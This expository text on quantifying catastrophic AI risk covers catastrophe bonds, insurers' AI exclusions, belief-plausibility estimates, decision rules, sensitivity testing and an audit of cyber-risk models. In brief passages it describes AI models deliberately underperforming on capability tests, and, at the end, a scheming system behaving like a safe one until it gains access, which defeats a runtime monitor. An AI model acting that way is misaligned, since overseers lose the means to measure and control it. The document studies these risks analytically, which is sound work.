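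AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. It assumes investors would lose an expected 2% of their money a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate them for uncertainty, so developers would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the bonds could raise about $350 million to $500 million. Developers with worse safety ratings would pay more.

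The 2% is a guess, but a wrong guess can do only limited damage to investors. If the true figure were 12%, they would roughly break even on average at the proposed rates. Defining the disaster is harder. A court ruling would be accurate but could take years, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a stated amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might not match the harm. A disaster would also probably lower AI share prices, so investors would lose on their shares at the same time.

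AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally show that investors disliked a bet they couldn't analyse. And $500 million is 0.005% of the $10 trillion mean loss for loss of control in the three-class example. Trout and colleagues expect AI agent insurance with limits in the billions to be achievable by 2030. They treat catastrophic risks from the most advanced models separately, as a case for mutuals, bonds and government backstops.

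### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers responded to AI by changing their contract wording. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and the one for general liability took effect in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and liability insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One filing, by W.R. Berkley, would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, Insurance Services Office confirmed it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

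Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own. Some firms are selling AI cover instead, usually with low limits. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

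CSIS explains the retreat with a standard list of nine conditions for insurability. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied the list to generative AI in 2025, and AI failed three of the conditions outright. According to CSIS, two of these concern the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another, but an insurer needs usable figures for both to estimate λ × mean loss. Losses from false AI output alone have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for the airline chatbot's invented refund policy, to claims of more than $100 million.

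Insurers' decisions to exclude AI losses are poor evidence about the size of catastrophic risk. Most of the exclusions concern ordinary lawsuits, which have risen fast, and an insurer may refuse a risk because it can't estimate the loss, even if the loss turns out to be small. The exclusions also leave businesses that use AI and victims to bear more of the harm.

### Reporting ignorance as ignorance

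An insurer can decline to give a price, but experts usually give a probability when a government asks for one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that this hides how little the expert knows. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown sides. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6. Two are known to be blank, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. A probability estimate based on the visible sides would be 1/3.

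For AI, he suggests three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

| | C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Confident expert | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignorant expert | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

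Both experts would answer "25%", but the first has weighed plenty of evidence and the second has almost none. Lohn applies this to the two groups of forecasters who gave AI catastrophe chances of 25% and 0.1%. Both groups could hold the same belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics had the numbers [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group had [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters for these numbers.

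The probability column depends on how the analyst treats ignorance. Lohn's formula divides the unknown part in the same ratio as the known part, which gives the ignorant expert a probability of 0.25. In a footnote, he describes ignorance as equivalent to a 50% prior, but splitting it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give 0.499. The results differ this much because the expert is so ignorant that the rule for dividing the unknown part determines nearly the whole probability.

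Combining experts' estimates requires more choices of this kind. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If they assign the rest to nothing happening, they partly contradict each other. One standard method, Dempster's rule, spreads the contradiction proportionally over the other possibilities and gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another, Yager's rule, counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that the methods can produce strange results and that experts have had more practice with probabilities.

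The case for single probabilities is that people have to act. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost $20 billion if it happened. The money is well spent if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% fall on either side of 5%, so they don't settle whether to spend it. Either choice treats the chance as above or below 5%, so the government may as well ask for the best available estimate. Even an expert who knows little about the catastrophe can give one by comparing its likelihood with that of a draw in Kaplan and Garrick's lottery.

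An expert can also express ignorance with a probability by stating how much evidence supports it. For example, if one expert's 25% rests on evidence equivalent to 250 events in 1,000 trials and another's on the equivalent of one event in four, an event in the next trial would raise the first estimate to 25.1% and the second to 40%. A probability stated this way conveys much of the information in Lohn's three numbers and can still be included in the sum. His two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against, are still useful because they show whether investigating before deciding would be worthwhile.

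### Three rules on one table

Suppose a government must decide whether to release a new AI system as it is, release it with safeguards, or cancel it. The system is either safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards will cause $1,000 billion in damage. Safeguards cost $30 billion and prevent three-quarters of the damage. Cancelling the system means giving up benefits worth $200 billion. The table gives the losses in billions of dollars, with expected losses for a 1% chance that the system is dangerous.

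| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Release with safeguards | 30 | 280 | 32.5 | 280 | 80 |
| Cancel | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same situation. If the system is dangerous, for example, releasing it costs $800 billion more than cancelling it. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

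Each rule leads to a different option. Releasing the system now minimizes expected loss, cancelling it minimizes the worst-case loss, and adding safeguards minimizes the maximum regret.

Only the expected-value rule needs a probability, but a rough estimate may be enough. Releasing now is best if the probability is below 4%, safeguards are best between 4% and 68%, and cancelling is best above 68%. At 25%, both of Lohn's experts would choose safeguards. But the ignorant expert's range from belief to plausibility covers all three options, so a study that could shift the estimate might be worth more than an immediate decision.

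The worst-case rule ignores probability. It would require cancelling the system even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, for the same reason that Nordhaus's society would pay to deflect the asteroid. The result also depends on who drew up the table. If an adviser pointed out that cancelling might lead a careless rival to release something worse, at a cost of $2,000 billion, the rule would require safeguards instead.

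Minimax regret is less extreme, but it has the odd defect that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone adds a fourth option that loses $400 billion if the system is safe and $50 billion if it is dangerous. None of the rules picks this option, but it raises the greatest regret of safeguards to $230 billion. The greatest regret of cancelling stays at $200 billion, so minimax regret now recommends cancelling.

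If the expected loss from a dangerous system is infinite, all three rules recommend cancelling, which is a simple case of the dismal theorem. The rules can't rank the options if cancelling could also lead to such a loss, for example through the careless rival, because every option then has an infinite expected loss, worst case and regret. The government could still compare how many events above $1 trillion and above $10 trillion each option leads to, and choose the option with fewer at every threshold it can estimate.

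## Testing a finished estimate

Comparing how often each option leads to losses above $1 trillion requires an estimate, and someone should look for flaws in that estimate before a government relies on it. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, which these models are meant to prevent. A reviewer can still test the estimate by changing parts of it and seeing how the total changes.

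### Six changes to try

The three-class example gives an expected loss of $16 billion a year: $1 billion from cyber catastrophes, $5 billion from biological ones and $10 billion from loss of control.

The reviewer can start by merging or splitting classes and having new experts estimate the resulting classes from scratch. The test needs new estimates because regrouping the existing ones can't change the total. Suppose one group put loss of control at 0.001 events a year. A second group, asked separately about AI systems that escape during testing and those that escape after release, gives 0.0008 for each, or 0.0016 combined. Total expected harm rises to $22 billion, though nothing about the world has changed. Either the experts' answers depend on the list they saw, or the two groups had different events in mind.

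The reviewer can look for double counting by writing a few dozen catastrophe stories and asking each specialist which ones their figure includes. If two specialists claim the same story, the total probably counts it twice. The reviewer can also compare the estimate with recorded losses. For example, if all cybercrime cost $500 billion a year before attackers had useful AI, but the analyst's no-AI figures for nine types of attack add up to $800 billion, the analyst has counted some losses twice or overestimated them.

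The next change is to the tail. Giving loss of control a Pareto tail left the total at $16 billion earlier because the mean loss stayed the same. But an expert who has a typical loss in mind has in effect fixed the median instead, which is $6.9 trillion in the example. The total then depends on the tail and the cap:

| Loss-of-control losses with a median of $6.9 trillion | Expected yearly loss, all classes |
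|---|---|
| Exponential | $16 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $19 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $47 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1, losses capped at $5,000 trillion | $29 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1, losses capped at $500 trillion | $24 billion |

No observation favours one row over another, so an analyst who publishes only the first row hides an almost threefold range.

Adding a common cause shows whether the analyst has wrongly treated separate classes as independent. In the earlier calculation, adding a hidden state in which safeguards sometimes fail everywhere at once almost tripled the chance of two or more catastrophes in a year. The estimates can also all be too low if tests understate what AI models can do, for example because a model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once analysts include it. If there is a 20% chance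 that tests have missed so much that all three frequencies are really five times as high, the expected total rises from $16 billion to $28.8 billion. Estimating more classes with the same tests would not average out this error, because every estimate would share it.

The last two tests are to name the class that dominates the total and to vary each input. Here the reviewer changes one frequency at a time:

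| Frequency changed | Total if divided by 10 | Total if multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | $15.1 billion | $25 billion |
| Biological | $11.5 billion | $61 billion |
| Loss of control | $7 billion | $106 billion |

Loss of control dominates here too. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and a reviewer should choose a range for each class that reflects the evidence. Varying one input at a time also misses the effect of errors in several inputs at once. If the frequency and the mean loss for loss of control are both ten times too low, the expected loss from that class alone is $1 trillion a year.

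### When the argument itself is wrong

All six tests keep the basic model, which may itself be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, model the problem badly or contain a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

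P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The expert's calculation supplies only the first of these four quantities.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Some people feared that this particle accelerator would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no probability for this, but one, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of figures below 10^−40. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for safety has a serious flaw, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it does. The second half of the formula is then 10^−9, which is 10^31 times as large as 10^−40, so improving the calculation from 10^−40 to 10^−60 would make no practical difference to the total.

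Both inputs to the 10^−9 are invented, so it isn't an estimate of the danger. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is especially hard to judge, and it need not be high, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. But one argument can't justify confidence in a figure of 10^−40. A second argument helps if it would fail only for unrelated reasons. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the 10^−9 would fall to 10^−12.

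Model error affects the larger probabilities in AI risk differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model behind the loss-of-control frequency of 0.001 is wrong. The combined figure is 0.0019, almost double, if the true frequency in that case is 0.01, and 0.0009 if it is zero. Allowing for error can hardly lower a probability of 10^−40, but it can raise or lower a frequency of 0.001. The possibility of a mistake is therefore not, by itself, a reason to raise an estimate of AI risk.

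### Using several models

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop with 22 experts about how to validate AI risk models. The participants suggested running sensitivity tests like those above and checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the figures. They also suggested testing individual parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novice hackers an AI model and compare their results with those of novices without one. An analyst can compare the measured difference with the risk model's figure for that step before using the study to revise the figure.

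Correlated inputs are particularly hard to handle because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters give ten pairs and ten parameters give 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is seldom justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But estimating 45 correlations from almost no data could add more error than it removes, which is a good reason to keep models small.

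The participants broadly agreed that the field needs several models side by side. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already average the forecasts of different models, giving more weight to those likely to predict well. Analysts of AI risk have no past catastrophes to score the models on, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement. They may get more from comparing how the models rank safeguards. Two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same safeguard as preventing more harm than another. Matching rankings are weaker evidence if both models use the same experts or benchmarks.

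Participants also noted that many current estimates are lower bounds because they cover only some scenarios. A regulator can use a lower bound to show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. If the scenarios in a model add up to $3 billion a year, and the figures are right, the total risk exceeds a limit of $2 billion, but it could also exceed a limit of $5 billion once the missing scenarios are included.

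### Three planted errors

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by planting errors. They replaced three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario, along with the explanations for those three, and then asked a cybersecurity expert to review the scenario.

| Step of the attack | Original | False figure | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; maybe 60% |
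| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three errors, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. One reviewer and three errors are too few to support that conclusion, since someone who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. This reviewer also knew that the scenario might contain false figures, which would make anyone more suspicious.

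The published log leaves out his comments on the other nine figures, so readers can't tell how many of those he also objected to. If he had objected to three of the 12 figures at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of picking all three false ones. If he had objected to six at random, the chance of including all three would have been 1 in 11, and if he had objected to all 12, he would have been certain to include them.

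The check also doesn't show that the original figures were right. The team warns in its notes that the sources for all three were weak, and the reviewer may have shared the team's assumptions. A better version would give several reviewers different numbers of planted errors, including none, and publish every objection.

### An audit of nine cyber risk models

SaferAI has published enough about its cyber models for outsiders to test them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply SaferAI's six steps to nine scenarios. The simplest is an amateur who tricks a small firm into paying a false invoice. The others are:

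- data theft with bought passwords;
- a broker who steals passwords and sells them;
- an attack that floods a company's systems with traffic;
- ransomware against a small company, and against a large one;
- sabotage of a small power utility, and of a large one, by a state's hackers;
- espionage against a weapons manufacturer.

For each scenario, the team estimated yearly damage at three levels of AI: no useful AI, the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves every task in two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). The best systems in the study solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

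The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

The October 2025 systems raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for invoice fraud. The hypothetical system raised it much further. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide each change among four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its change. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per attack, damage per attack would account for two-thirds of the increase. In the actual results,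 no factor had the largest share in every scenario, and attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any.

Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The main text gives these results on the tests:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merge or split classes | Unreported | No comparison of a narrow scenario with a broader one |
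| Double counting | Passes within scenarios, doubtful between them | The password broker's damage includes ransomware attacks by buyers |
| Swap the tail and the cap | Fails | Every input has an upper limit, with no alternatives reported |
| Add a common cause | Passes in part | Steps within a scenario are linked, but the scenarios are not |
| Name the dominant class | Unreported | No combined total |
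| Vary each input | Passes | All four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty |
| Allow for model error | Unreported | No probability that the model is wrong |

The estimate's most serious failure is its handling of the tail. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that experts find extreme losses hard to judge intuitively. They recommend modelling the tail separately but have not yet done so.

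The shape of the experts' ranges may even have reversed some results. Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because Claude's answers described the AI tools of the time as a slight hindrance to skilled attackers, and partly because Claude gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than those in the no-AI baseline. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $21 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of $5 million. If the corresponding estimates with AI are $1 million, $3 million and $5 million, the mean is $3 million. Expected damage therefore falls by 40% even though the most likely damage rises by half.

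The choice of estimator also mattered a great deal. For ransomware against small companies, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. If the same gap exists in the other scenarios, either the published increases are far too small or the human experts would have overestimated them. The models also don't account for Claude as a shared source of error, though one bias in its answers could shift eight of the nine results together.

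Some errors were visible without outcome data. Claude sometimes predicted that an AI system would help less if it could solve a harder task, even though it could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every task.

It is unclear whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve, which probably biases the estimates upward. Leaving out entirely new kinds of attack biases them downward. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest relying on the estimates for the direction of change and for setting priorities. Even the direction of change is doubtful in the two scenarios where damage fell.

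Some predictions could eventually be tested against real data. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report that one ransomware model predicts each group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data once AI systems solve all of BountyBench. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice. The absence of a rise would be stronger evidence against the model than a rise would be for it, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and something else could cause a rise.

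### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

An estimate that passes its tests can still go out of date. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted analysts to keep a list of every assumption and the evidence for it, so that analysts could see which assumptions new information undermines. Participants generally agreed that analysts should update a model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates.

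CENTRY, the monitoring system that Banerjee and Raju propose, would continually update its risk estimate for a single AI system in use. It predicts the system's next interaction with its surroundings and measures how far the actual interaction differs. It then infers which hidden problem in the system's data, hardware, or models or algorithms could explain the difference, and revises its probabilities. CENTRY treats these risks as slow to change and separates them from ordinary variation in the system's behaviour. If the estimated risk exceeds a budget, CENTRY restricts how the system uses the component responsible.

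In a simplified example with one component, a model has a 5% chance of being in a risky state. A risky model behaves unexpectedly in 10% of interactions, and a safe one in 1%. One unexpected interaction multiplies the odds of the risky state by ten, which raises its probability from 5% to about 34%. Each ordinary interaction then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, so after 20 of them the probability falls to about 7%.

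These probabilities are not yet estimates of harm. Banerjee and Raju state that CENTRY does not directly measure the total risk, the size of the losses or the probabilities of harmful outcomes. Someone else has to decide how much harm each risk rating represents, which requires the same unknown loss distributions. Banerjee and Raju also concede that behaviour alone may not show which component is responsible.

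Updating also works only if risky and safe systems behave differently before a catastrophe. If a scheming system behaved exactly like a safe one until it had the access it wanted, every interaction would be equally likely from either one, and the estimate would stay at 5% however long CENTRY monitored the system.
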